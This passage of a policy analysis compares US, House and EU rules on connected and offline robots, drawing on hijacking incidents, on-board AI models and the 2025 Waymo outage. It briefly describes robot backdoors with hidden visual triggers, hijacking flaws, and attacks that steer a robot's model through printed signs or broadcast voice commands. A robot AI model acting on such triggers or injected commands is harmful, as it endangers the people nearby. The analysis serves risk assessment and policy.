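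A speed floor does have one good effect, because it excludes robots whose only incoming signal is GPS, at 50 bits per second. But it measures the danger of spying much better than the danger of hijacking. Live video needs a reasonably fast connection, while an order to turn left and accelerate might take only 100 bytes, which a radio running at a twentieth of the legal threshold can deliver in less than a tenth of a second. A robot lawnmower that took its orders over a slow long-range radio would fall outside the definition, but a stranger could still take control of it. Few robots work this way now, but more might if a slow radio became the cheapest way to avoid the law.

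Because of the word "wired", a humanoid that always operates offline may count as a connected device under American law. If its update cable plugs into an ordinary Ethernet port, the robot contains a component capable of a fast network connection, even when nothing is plugged in. Its maker could argue that a service port isn't network connectivity, but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) takes the view that the precise wording rules out easy arguments for hardwired robots.

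A device needs very little intelligence to meet the definition. Crowell & Moring reports that on 20 August 2026 the FCC updated its guidance to say that automated guided vehicles, the carts that carry goods around warehouses, may qualify even if they follow predefined paths. Such a cart may contain no learned model. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) calls the listing the most consequential measure so far aimed at the hardware of AI, but notes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from.

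Several kinds of machine are excluded however well connected they are:

- connected road vehicles of any weight, and vehicles that run only on rails;
- uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles;
- medical devices, including surgical robots and powered wheelchairs;
- fixed robots for industrial or medical use, such as the arms on a production line.

Other rules account for some of these gaps. The Covered List has had a separate entry for foreign-made drones since December 2025, and the Commerce Department has its own rule for connected cars. Excluding fixed robots is harder to justify on grounds of connectivity alone, because a factory arm on a company network can receive a malicious command as easily as a warehouse cart can, and the arm is usually stronger. The exclusion makes more sense if the concern is robots that carry cameras through homes and that a hijacker could steer. On that view,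 the arms in the unstaffed factory are a low priority, though an attacker who altered the joints they make could cause problems far from the factory.

### Foreign production

A robot that meets the definition can still be lawfully authorised if it isn't "foreign-produced". The listing takes that term's meaning from the Buy American rules, which govern federal agencies' purchases. A product is domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than a set share of its total component cost.

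Law firms disagree about what that share will be from 2029. K&L Gates puts it at 65% now and 70% from 2029, attributing the numbers to the FCC's published answers to common questions. Steptoe, Sidley and Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) all give 75% for 2029. The regulation itself, 48 CFR 25.101 (*25.101 General*), confirms the 75% figure, setting the share at 65% for items delivered from 2024 to 2028 and 75% for items delivered from 2029.

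The five-point difference between 70% and 75% could decide whether a product is legal to launch. For example, a robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, $7,200 of them American, counts as domestic in 2028. In 2029 it would pass at 70% but fails at 75%, so its manufacturer would have to replace more than $300 worth of foreign parts with American ones or seek a special approval for any new model.

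This test does not depend on who controls the robot. Sidley notes that foreign design and development don't disqualify a machine, since the Buy American rules depend only on where the manufacturer built it and what its components cost. A humanoid designed and updated from Shenzhen could therefore count as domestic if a factory in Ohio built it mostly from American parts. A delivery robot from an American company with American software would count as foreign if its Korean motors and Japanese battery made up half the cost of its parts, because parts from allied countries don't count as domestic.

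Sidley draws a comparison with the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which depends on a link to China or Russia and phases in its bans, from model year 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware. If the danger is that a hostile government could give orders through a manufacturer, that link is a better proxy than the price of a robot's motors. But officials would have to trace ownership and the origin of code, which is much harder than auditing a bill of materials.

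### The incidents behind the listing

K&L Gates describes three security failures that the Determination cites as evidence.

The largest incident involved household robots. In early 2026 someone discovered a vulnerability that gave remote access to thousands of them in homes worldwide, reportedly as many as 7,000. It exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and detailed room maps. This is good evidence for the argument about data, and for the argument that one shared flaw can expose thousands of robots.

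In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. An attacker could take over one robot and use it to look for others nearby, which raised the possibility of a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked machines that grows by itself. K&L Gates does not say how many robots were affected. The risk of a takeover spreading between nearby robots is a reason for the legal definition of connection to include local radio as well as the internet.

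The remaining item is an April 2025 report of a possible backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots, meaning a hidden way in that was there when customers bought them. It would have given an outsider access to the robots' cameras and full control of their movements. Again, there is no count of machines. A backdoor is more worrying than an ordinary flaw if the manufacturer put it there deliberately, but K&L Gates describes this one only as "potentially pre-installed", and engineers sometimes leave maintenance access open through carelessness.

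K&L Gates is right that the risk is not purely theoretical. The three incidents it describes show that outsiders can reach robots, sometimes large numbers of them, through their connections, and in some cases can control the robots' movement as well as their data. In the firm's account, none of the incidents involved a robot injuring anyone.

The three cited incidents are much weaker evidence for the origin test. The Determination was about foreign-made robots, so it cited foreign-made robots, and these cases don't show how often American ones fail. If most household robots on sale are foreign, most of the flawed ones will be foreign too, even if American companies are just as careless. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious flaws per model in each group, which the incidents don't provide.

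### Vacuums in, domestic robots out

The FCC seems to have included robot vacuum cleaners deliberately. Its guidance lists robot vacuums and robot lawnmowers as covered if they meet the definition, and Sidley argues that consumer devices were intended targets, since the government's evidence included the flaw in household robots. Tom's Hardware, following The Verge, suggested that the FCC might have banned new foreign-made vacuums inadvertently.

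The robot vacuum in the test cases is covered if it is foreign-made and a new model, although no physical limit would cover it. Including it is reasonable if the law is meant to address the data the vacuum's sensors collect.

The more serious complaint is that the listing doesn't cover an American vacuum with the same flaw, even though a stranger could see into a bedroom through its camera just as easily. A rule aimed only at insecure connections would depend on how secure the connection is, and would treat the American vacuum the same as a listed one.

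The government argues that foreign production adds risks of its own. The FCC's notice quotes the Determination's claim that relying on foreign-made robots creates unacceptable supply and cybersecurity weaknesses, and that the data these robots collect could help foreign intelligence services. A domestic manufacturer can be negligent, but Beijing can't order it to hand over its servers, and American courts have jurisdiction over its directors. Foreign producers can ask the Department of War to exempt a particular robot.

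This reply is partly convincing. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a real problem, but it has little to do with network connectivity, because a country that imported all its humanoid robots would be just as dependent if they were offline. The fear of a hostile manufacturer does concern connectivity, but the test measures the wrong thing because it allows foreign software and restricts motors from allied countries. Addressing either concern would still leave the owner of a badly secured American robot unprotected.

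The listing also leaves most of the present danger in place. According to the FCC's fact sheet, people can keep the robots they have, shops can keep importing and selling already approved models, and the change doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. This is understandable, because removing robots from people's homes would be expensive and unpopular. But it means the listing limits future imports and does nothing directly about the thousands of machines that prompted it.

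### The House provision on humanoids

Section 163 of the House of Representatives' annual defence bill is narrower. It would stop the Department of Defense, but not private buyers, from buying or leasing certain humanoid robots linked to foreign adversaries, including China.

The committee's version of the text, as reproduced on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, covers only humanoids with a wired or wireless network connection. They must also be commercially available, be for general-purpose use around people, and have jointed arms capable of dexterous work and some AI-based autonomy. The definition sets no minimum speed. It expressly excludes robots "incapable of network connectivity," industrial robots permanently installed in controlled manufacturing areas, and assistive medical devices.

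The ban would apply if an adversary, or a company under its control, did any of the following:

- produced or developed the robot;
- supplied its firmware, software, AI models, remote updates or cloud services;
- controlled remote access to it, its maintenance, its data transmission or its updates.

A test based on remote access or control tracks the danger much more closely than one based on the cost of parts. A humanoid built in Ohio and updated from Shenzhen would be banned, while one with a few ordinary Chinese components would be allowed if those components gave nobody remote access or control. The provision also treats isolation as a safeguard, since the Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for security testing and research if the robot stayed off the department's operational networks and in a physically isolated or "air-gapped" place, meaning one with no link to outside networks.

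The definition's weakness is its emphasis on having arms and being around people. A robot dog with a camera and no hands can map a military base as well as a humanoid can. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, a critique of such definitions from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that robots of other shapes have the same potential for data theft and remote access. It cites a separate House bill that defines humanoids and quadrupeds by whether they move on two or four limbs, which leaves out a robot with six.

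That separate bill is easy to confuse with section 163 because both have the short title GUARD Act. The House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements* describes the stand-alone bill. Security agencies would review humanoids and quadrupeds from adversary countries and put the risky ones on the Covered List. The FCC's July listing has already done most of this for new models, and it applies to foreign robots in general.

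Section 163 had not become law by 8 December 2026, and its prospects looked doubtful. The full House passed the defence bill on 22 July, according to Cleary Trade Watch. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 8 December the House committee released what *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) called the final version. Its contents list (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026) shows no humanoid section under procurement, where section 163 had been, or under research. Negotiators can move a provision to another part of a bill, so this doesn't prove that they dropped it. The Senate released its own version the same day, and *NDAA Proposal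 Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that the two still differed.

### The EU's broader definition

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, uses connection as its main test. It applies to hardware and software whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The connection can be physical, through a wire or radio waves, or logical, through a software interface. The Act sets no minimum speed or weight, no requirement that the product move, and no test of origin.

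The terms "indirect" and "reasonably foreseeable" cover the two cases in which a narrower definition would be easiest to avoid. The first is a robot that reaches the internet through its owner's phone. The second is a robot whose manufacturer says that the Wi-Fi chip is there for testing and nobody is supposed to switch it on.

The Act uses this definition to impose security duties, so it can reasonably cover baby monitors and accounting software as well as robots. The definition would be too broad for a ban. A manufacturer must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

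If a Chinese company made all five test cases as new models, the three laws would classify them as follows. The House provision covers only military purchases.

| Test case | US listing | House provision | Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum | Covered | Outside, as it has no arms | Covered |
| Offline humanoid | Covered if its cable port counts as a network component | Outside if it is incapable of joining a network | Probably covered, because of the update cable |
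| Unstaffed factory | Outside, as the arms are fixed | Outside | Covered |
| Drone fleet | Outside, but under the separate drone entry | Outside | Covered, unless certified under EU aviation law |
| Identical household robots | Each covered if over 4.4 pounds | Each covered only if it has dexterous arms | Each covered |

The European approach treats foreign and domestic robot vacuums alike, which answers the main complaint against the American listing. It works less well when the manufacturer is itself the threat. A company that intended to obey a foreign intelligence service could supply prompt updates for five years and report every flaw that criminals exploited while keeping its own access. The Act also lets most manufacturers assess their own products. The EU's duties look like the better response to ordinary carelessness, which probably explains most insecure robots, but guarding against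 deliberate hostility also seems to require something like the House's question about who controls the updates.

### Restricting the link itself

All of these laws use connection to decide which robots they cover. In RAND's report on robot catastrophes, Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the connection itself by barring robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources and allowing software updates only by cable.

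In practice, "authorised" would usually mean cryptographically signed. The owner's controller or the manufacturer's server signs each message with a secret key, and the robot ignores any message without a valid signature, including anything a stranger in the street sends. The rule would suit the drone fleet, which can't work without radio but needs orders from only one operator.

Such a rule stops outsiders but doesn't protect against a manufacturer that planted a backdoor, because the manufacturer is an authorised source. If a thief steals the signing key, the robot will accept the thief's commands as the company's. Restricting what a robot receives also doesn't restrict what it transmits, so a machine that accepted no outside orders could still send its camera pictures to a server in another country. Protecting privacy would need a second rule about where the data may go.

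Vermeer and colleagues fear that "one software update" could turn a popular robot into a weapon. Updating robots by cable slows such an attack. A hijacker who could have changed 10,000 robots overnight has to wait while people plug them in one by one, and somebody may notice after the first hundred.

It delays repairs by just as much. If a technician needs half an hour for each of the 10,000 household robots, a single security fix takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person, not counting travel. The company could mail cables to the owners instead, but many people wouldn't use them. Until the robots are fixed, anyone who has read about the flaw could exploit it on those that still have some other wireless link.

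The proposal also conflicts with European law. The Cyber Resilience Act expects automatic security updates by default where applicable, with an opt-out for users. The FCC has also kept software fixes lawful for robots it had already approved. Both regulators evidently consider slow repairs a bigger everyday danger than malicious updates. The cited incidents mostly support this view, since the household and Unitree cases involved flaws that needed fixing quickly.

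RAND's priority is a much rarer and much worse event, so the disagreement is partly about how large a harm the law should plan for. The answer can differ between robots. A cable rule would inconvenience owners of robot vacuums for little benefit, since a vacuum can't do much physical damage whoever controls it. The rule is easier to justify for a strong humanoid with a capable on-board model, particularly where one employer owns a few dozen and has a technician on site.

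The two proposals would be very different to enforce. An inspector can easily verify that a robot has no radio, because the parts are missing, and a hacker abroad cannot install them. A robot with a radio that accepts commands only from authorised senders looks the same as one that accepts them from anyone, and telling them apart takes a security test that someone has to repeat after each major update. Under the cable rule, a regulator who wants the robot isolated also has to inspect the technician's laptop, which probably went online to download the update.

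## Whether a disconnected robot can still be dangerous

Removing a robot's data link is the surest protection against remote hijacking, so it is tempting to exempt disconnected robots from regulation altogether. The House provision already leaves out humanoids that can't join a network, though it is concerned only with foreign control. A general exemption would need a broader argument, with two premises:

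1. A robot can do serious harm only with commands from an outsider or intelligence from an outside computer.
2. Without a data link, neither can reach it.

If both premises are true, a disconnected robot is safe enough to leave alone. The argument is strongest for hijacking, since all the incidents behind the US listing involved some kind of connection. It is weak for accidents and misuse by the owner, and on-board models are making it weaker for hijacking too.

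### Harm without an outside command

The first premise is false for accidents. If a motor in the offline humanoid's arm fails while it carries a pan of boiling water past a child, the child can be burned whether or not the robot is online. Perlo and colleagues list several causes of accidental harm that don't require a network, including hardware faults, badly specified goals, and the "reality gap", which is the difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the real world. In 1979, long before factories put their robots online, a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan killed a worker, Robert Williams.

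Disconnecting a robot also doesn't stop people with physical access from misusing it. An owner, an employee or a thief can give the humanoid instructions in person, and a jailbreak works as well that way as over the internet.

Disconnection offers some protection. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a compromised robot lets a criminal attack with less risk of injury or identification. A criminal who hijacks a robot from abroad gets that benefit in full, while one who has to give the order in person gets less of it, because neighbours, cameras and sales records may connect them with the machine. But if the robot can follow an instruction such as "wait until Friday", the criminal regains some of the benefit because they can leave before it acts.

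Harmful behaviour can also be inside the robot before anyone cuts the link. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker secretly alters a model so that it misbehaves only when a trigger appears. The trigger might be a symbol on a T-shirt in view of the robot's camera, and tests that never include the symbol would not reveal the backdoor. The offline humanoid is exposed to this kind of attack whenever a technician updates it, and once the backdoor is installed, the attacker doesn't need to contact the robot again.

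Unintended mistakes can persist in the same way. Suppose an employer tells the humanoid to keep a fire exit clear, and it drags away a wheelchair with somebody in it. If the robot were connected, its maker could hear about this in the morning and correct every other unit by evening. The offline humanoid will keep the same goal until someone corrects it in person.

### Commands without a data link

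An attacker can reach any useful robot through its sensors as well as through a data link, which the second premise treats as the only route. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange a visual scene or written instruction that the robot's model interprets as a reason to do something dangerous. A printed sign could be enough, and an inspector can't remove a robot's camera as easily as its radio.

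An attack of this kind usually requires someone to be near the robot, which limits its scale. Sound may be an exception. In 2017 a Burger King television advert activated viewers' Google Home speakers by speaking their wake phrase. A household robot that accepts commands from any voice could have the same weakness, and a single broadcast could reach thousands of these robots even if none had wireless hardware. Requiring the robot to recognise its owner's voice would help, though recordings and imitations might still work.

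### What robots can do offline

The second premise also assumes that a robot without a link lacks the intelligence to do much. This was reasonable when capable models needed a data centre, but it became much weaker in June 2025, when Google DeepMind released a model that controls robots without an internet connection, as ETCentric's *Google Gemini Robotics On-Device Controls Robots Locally* (2025) reported. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*, it takes 250 milliseconds to go from perception to action.

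The successor came out on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), compares the two generations on two robots that were new to them. With the most training data, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the first robot and from 33.3% to 75.6% on the second. That is a large improvement in about a year, but the new model still failed nearly half the time on the first robot and about a quarter of the time on the second.

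It also couldn't run the offline humanoid by itself. Google DeepMind says the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks and robots that have many joints, and that its safety evaluation mainly covered two-armed robots standing in place. A larger model in the same family walks a humanoid around a room.

Other companies are closer to an offline humanoid. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the US robot maker Figure AI, shows a humanoid unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, and reloading and starting the machine in four minutes, using only on-board sensors and no human help. On-board sensors don't prove on-board computing, but Sacra's investor profile, *Figure AI*, says the Helix model runs entirely on the robot's own chips. The video demonstration doesn't show how reliable the robot is. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes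 were plastic, the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and nobody knows how the robot would do in a different kitchen.

The hardware is also ordinary. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *How a Mac mini powers a staggeringly capable robot without human training* described how Apple researchers used a small desktop computer to steer a Unitree humanoid through unfamiliar rooms.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 such models on computers that fit in a robot. The models were open, had up to about 8 billion parameters, and were tested in 19 configurations. The benchmark's simulated robot carries out an action every 50 milliseconds, and 10 of the 19 configurations produced actions fast enough to keep up on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots. The fastest took 77 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions and the slowest took 6.3 seconds. These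 figures measure only speed, so a model that kept up may still have done the task badly.

Two of their results matter for a legal limit on on-board computing, one of the three features in RAND's dangerous combination. Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in speed, so a cap on parameters would poorly identify robots that can act in real time. Better software and lower numerical precision also made one model 7.2 times faster on the same chip, so a robot that is too slow to be dangerous when an inspector approves it might later become fast enough without any change to its hardware.

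An outside computer still helps. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a powerful server reached over Wi-Fi responded up to about three times faster than a computer on the robot, even including network delay. Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill and colleagues (2026), in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?*, report that moving the AI off the robot can also improve its success at tasks. But Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026), in *Characterizing VLA Models*, say that robots must run vision-language-action models locally to react in time. Differences in network quality probably explain the disagreement, since a factory can install excellent Wi-Fi while a delivery robot depends on whatever signal is available along its route.

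So the second premise is partly right, because a disconnected robot will usually be less capable than the best connected one. But many harmful acts take little intelligence, and a robot that can load a dishwasher can probably also turn on a gas cooker.

Disconnection may remove some of the intelligence that makes a robot safer. Google DeepMind recommends pairing its on-device model with a separate reasoning model for "semantic safety", which means recognising when a request would have dangerous consequences. Parada calls the company's latest reasoning model its safest for robots, and says it can stop a robot when someone comes too close. Google offers that model through its online AI Studio. A manufacturer of offline robots would have to fit a reasoning model on board or sell the robot without one. The provider of an online model can also refuse requests and close a customer's account, which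 it can't do once the whole model is in the customer's robot.

Military drones are the clearest evidence that a robot can still do harm after losing its link. Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, and some of their drones can now finish an attack using on-board vision after losing the operator's signal. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, but the cable still connects them to an operator. In most such attacks a person has already chosen the target. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that armies were using AI-controlled drones with lethal intent but that fully autonomous robots weren't yet common in combat. The drones are therefore better evidence that a machine can complete a harmful task offline than that it would choose one.

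### What the defender loses

Disconnection also takes away at least three ways to prevent harm: stopping the robot remotely, repairing its software quickly and finding out where it is.

Robotaxis show how much a regulator can do with a connected fleet. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported on 17 November that the company responded by pausing freeway driving across the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas. A single company that controls every car's routes can do this quickly. To keep offline humanoids off staircases, the same regulator would have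 to find the owners and ask them.

Finding disconnected robots could take a while. The manufacturer knows who bought each one, but some owners will have moved or sold their robots. A disconnected robot also can't report its position if it is stolen. The manufacturer learns less about near misses too, because nobody receives the robot's logs unless a technician collects them.

Some of these tools have local substitutes. A large stop button on the robot's back works without a radio, if someone can safely reach it. The law could also require the software to expire, so that an offline robot stops working if a technician hasn't updated it for, say, 90 days. This would limit how long a known fault or a stolen robot stayed in use. It wouldn't help before the software expired, and it would be a poor rule for a robot that someone depends on to get out of bed.

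### RAND's radio rules

Vermeer and colleagues include both sides of this trade-off in one list of possible policies. They suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources and sending updates only by cable. But the same list would also require robots to have

- an encrypted wireless channel through which authorised people can direct the robot, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots;
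- a receiver for "keep away" signals, which an oil refinery could broadcast to warn off drones, for example;
- a receiver for shutdown orders;
- a beacon that announces the robot's location and status to people and machines nearby.

The offline humanoid has no radio, so it would comply with the ban but violate the first three of these requirements. A lamp and a buzzer might satisfy the fourth, because Vermeer and colleagues accept lights and sounds as beacons for warehouse robots.

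The items on the list don't strictly contradict each other, because the ban exempts an authorised human controller and a beacon only transmits. Vermeer and colleagues also present the items as examples whose practical trade-offs would need careful thought, so nobody has to adopt them all. Together, the items support a narrow, well-protected link more than no link.

It is hard to decide who should be authorised to send a keep-away signal. A refinery's signal is useful only if every robot obeys it, including robots from companies the refinery has never dealt with. If the signal is unencrypted and unsigned, anyone who copies it can drive delivery robots out of a street. If each message needs a secret key, thousands of refineries, airports and hospitals must either keep a key safe or depend on a central body that does. Every additional keyholder makes a leak more likely, and a leaked key might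 work on every robot in the country.

Limiting what the channel can carry can reduce the danger. If the receiver accepts only "stop" and "stay out", someone who steals the key can halt robots but can't steer them. The shutdown circuit could also be separate from the main computer, so that a hijacker who controlled the robot's software couldn't disable the circuit. The channel would still be worth attacking, because stopping thousands of robots at a bad moment could hurt people, for example if a humanoid lost power halfway down a staircase and fell on someone.

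For this reason, Vermeer and colleagues want a robot that is shutting down to avoid people first, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land may have to choose the least harmful place to crash. These priorities are sensible, but they are hard to follow for a robot that is shutting down because something has gone wrong.

These receivers would do little to stop a malicious owner, who could remove the antenna. They are better suited to malfunctions and remote hijacking, where the owner also wants the robot to stop.

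### When the link fails

A robot that relies on a link needs a rule for what to do when it loses the link. The usual choices are to stop, return or continue.

| Response | Where it works | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A vacuum or warehouse cart, which can stand still safely | A car blocks the road, and a drone can't simply stop in the air |
| Return | A drone with enough battery and a clear route home | The robot may not know where it is, or the route may have changed |
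| Continue | A robot that has everything it needs on board | Nobody can correct a mistaken or malicious task |

The choice also affects security. If a drone lands when it loses its signal, the police can stop it by jamming it, but so can a thief who wants its parcel. If it keeps flying, neither can stop it this way. Some designers of machines that can copy themselves would exploit this dependence on a signal by making each copy require one from outside.

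An offline humanoid robot in effect always keeps operating without a connection. This is a reason to test it more thoroughly before sale than a robot whose maker can intervene later.

The best-documented example of a fleet having trouble operating without enough outside help came during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A substation fire left about 30% of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

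Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the outages began around noon and caused its cars no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation started to far exceed the usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

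Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The company says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the local transport authority (SFCTA), says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This can't be right if only 829 were there, and the authority probably counted stops as cars. Its other main figure, that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, fits the filing well, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

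According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

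The stalled cars probably didn't stop because they lost their signal. The power cut did affect mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) discussed the cars as an example of what happens when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Soon afterwards, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's filing supports something like the last of these, since it describes a backlog and doesn't mention a loss of signal.

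A robot with a working radio link can still go without help if nobody is free to answer it. Hawkins (2026) reported two months later, in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes, even if all 70 assistants had ignored every other city.

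More remote assistants might not have solved everything, because they advise the cars but don't drive them. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the cars can reject their suggestions.

The case also includes evidence for on-board capability. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could evidently manage most of the time, but a rule meant to make them more cautious left some of them standing in the road. Part of Waymo's solution was to tell the cars when an area had lost power, so that they would send fewer requests. Waymo sent this change to the whole fleet over the same kind of link, and an offline fleet couldn't have received it.

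Smith's commentary comes closest to turning the incident into a legal standard. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue, such as being parked at the roadside. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as this condition. Smith would classify a car as level 4, the level for cars that don't need a human to rescue them, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for help. If it just stops in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

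The same idea would work for other robots. An inspector could cut the link during a test, or leave every request for help unanswered for an hour, and watch what the robot does. The carrying robot should put down its load, and the drone should find somewhere to land. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), would go further and have regulators require some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable for a large fleet, because a power cut was enough to delay an ambulance.

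### How much harm one offline machine can do

A robot's battery puts a limit on how far it can go. If the offline humanoid walks at 5 km/h and its battery lasts two hours, it can get

5 km/h × 2 h = 10 km

from where it started, or 5 km if it has to come back. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, more than twice the land area of San Francisco, but the robot can follow only one path through it.

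Running the AI on board shortens the time a robot can operate on one charge. *Offload or Overload* (2026) gives figures for the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses about 30 watts for its motors and sensors. With a 70-watt computer on board, it would run for a little over two hours. If an outside computer ran the AI and the robot carried only a 6-watt device to relay data, it would run for six hours. *ROSA* (2026) reports that on-board computing can cut the operating time of Figure AI's earlier humanoid, the Figure 02, by up to about half.

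But batteries are only a temporary limit, because a robot with hands can plug itself into a wall socket. If it alternated two hours of walking with two hours of charging, it could cover 60 km a day. Figure AI already claims that its humanoids can work eight-hour shifts without human intervention, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts*. A regulator shouldn't rely on the battery to contain a robot, whether these shifts take one charge or several.

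The limit on the damage a robot can do is no firmer. Without tools, the humanoid can fall on someone or hit them, which might kill one person and perhaps a few more before somebody stopped it. With a tool or a can of petrol, it could do far more damage, depending mostly on what was nearby. The San Francisco fire, which did not involve robots, shows that damage at a single substation can affect hundreds of thousands of people.

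A disconnected robot could cause a mass-casualty event if it is large enough and reaches a crowd. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A driverless lorry with a malicious task already stored on board might do the same without a connection.

It's much harder to see how one offline machine could cause an irreparable catastrophe. In Vermeer and colleagues' table of threats from AGI-enabled robots, the worst entry for an individual attacker is a mass-casualty event, and only organised groups and hostile states have entries for catastrophic damage. This is only indirect support, because the table sorts threats by attacker and not by the number of robots. Still, a single machine can be in only one place, and people can surround it, block its way or wait for its battery to run down.

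Disconnecting a humanoid robot does little to reduce the risk of injury from that one machine. The robot can still drop a load on someone, obey a violent owner or act on a fault from its last update, and it may be harder to stop. It should meet the same limits on force and pass the same tests as a connected humanoid.

Disconnection does much more to prevent sabotage and spying through many machines. A stranger abroad can't steer the humanoid or watch through its cameras, so the law could reasonably excuse it from rules about securing a live connection. But disconnection doesn't stop anything that reaches many robots before they go offline. A backdoor in the update file could end up in every robot the technicians visit, and identical offline robots could still fail together.

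Disconnection probably helps most in preventing catastrophe, because an attacker can't redirect offline robots as events unfold or call on them at short notice. But an attacker who prepared them in advance could set them all to start the same task at the same time, because an on-board clock doesn't need a network.

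## Access to manufacturing

Access to manufacturing is an obvious candidate for a legal test because a robot that could build more robots would not be limited to what a single machine can do. But the phrase could describe anything from a welding arm in a car plant to a machine that copies itself. A law that didn't define it might restrict half a million ordinary factory arms a year.

### Four meanings of the phrase

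- Operating a machine in a factory. An arm that loads metal into a lathe has access to manufacturing in this weak sense. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the world produced about 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Such an arm can crush a worker, but fences and limits on force already deal with that.
- Making hazardous goods. A robot might mix explosives or fill cylinders with chlorine. The product would be just as dangerous if people had made it. What automation removes is the worker who might notice a strange order and refuse to fill it.
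- Making robots. A factory of this kind adds to the number of machines in the world, but only as fast as its owner can buy parts and find customers. Most of its products today are harmless. Wheeled robots, mainly vacuum cleaners, accounted for about 33 million units in 2025.
- Running a production system that can copy itself. This system would make robots, the machines that make robots, and the parts for both. Its growth could compound, and no supplier or worker could stop it by declining to take part.

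Nobody has built an industrial system that can copy itself. This kind of system still matters most for catastrophic risk, because it could in principle turn a few machines into a great many without human help.

### How a machine could copy itself

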